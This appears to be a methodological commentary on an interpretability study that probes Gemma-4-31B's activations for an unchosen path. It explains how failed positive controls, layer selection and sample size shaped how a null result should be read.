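In Sion's *Before the Choice* (November 2026), a positive control changed the interpretation of a null result. The first probe for the path that Gemma-4-31B did not choose did worse than a baseline that used the model's choice and a few features of the text. Sion then found that the probe could not reliably identify place labels printed in the prompt, so its failure did not show whether the model encoded the unchosen path.

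The redesigned experiment used pairs of descriptions. In each description, the unchosen path had two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two descriptions in a pair swapped them. The probe had to pick the rewarded continuation, where chance accuracy was 50%. It compared the activations just before the model's answer with the activations at each candidate's label. In the main condition, the labels came before any line that differed between the two descriptions, so their activations were identical in both. Only the activations before the answer could indicate which continuation was rewarded.

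As a positive control, Sion required the probe to identify the first stop on the *chosen* path from 12 candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. With 2,000 descriptions, it reached 0.399. Because the control failed, Sion classified the accuracy of 0.479 on the unchosen path as inconclusive, though it would otherwise have looked like a clear null result.

There were two reasons for the failure. First, Sion had chosen the layer by its score on the unchosen path, but those scores were close to chance, so the choice was close to random. At a different layer, the control reached 0.752. Second, the control's score was still rising with more data, from 0.394 with about 218 training descriptions to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Sion then added 3,000 descriptions and chose the layer by the control's score instead. On new examples, the control reached 0.886, and a second control, the continuation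 of the chosen path, reached 0.756.

Accuracy on the unchosen path was then 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18), based on 141 independent groups of descriptions. Sion did not conclude that the model lacks a representation of the unchosen path.

That caution seems right, because although the interval makes an accuracy much above 0.56 unlikely, Sion had not specified the smallest effect that would matter. Both controls were also much stronger than the signal being tested, and the width of the interval suggests that the experiment could reliably detect only accuracies of about 0.56 or more. When the labels came after the lines that differed, the probe identified the unchosen continuation with an accuracy of 0.703. The null result therefore applies only to what the activations before the answer contribute when the labels' own activations cannot help.

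Sion considered a final test with about 600 new groups but decided against it, estimating that it would have only a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02. Judging by the width of the interval, reaching an 80% chance would require more than 1,000 usable groups.
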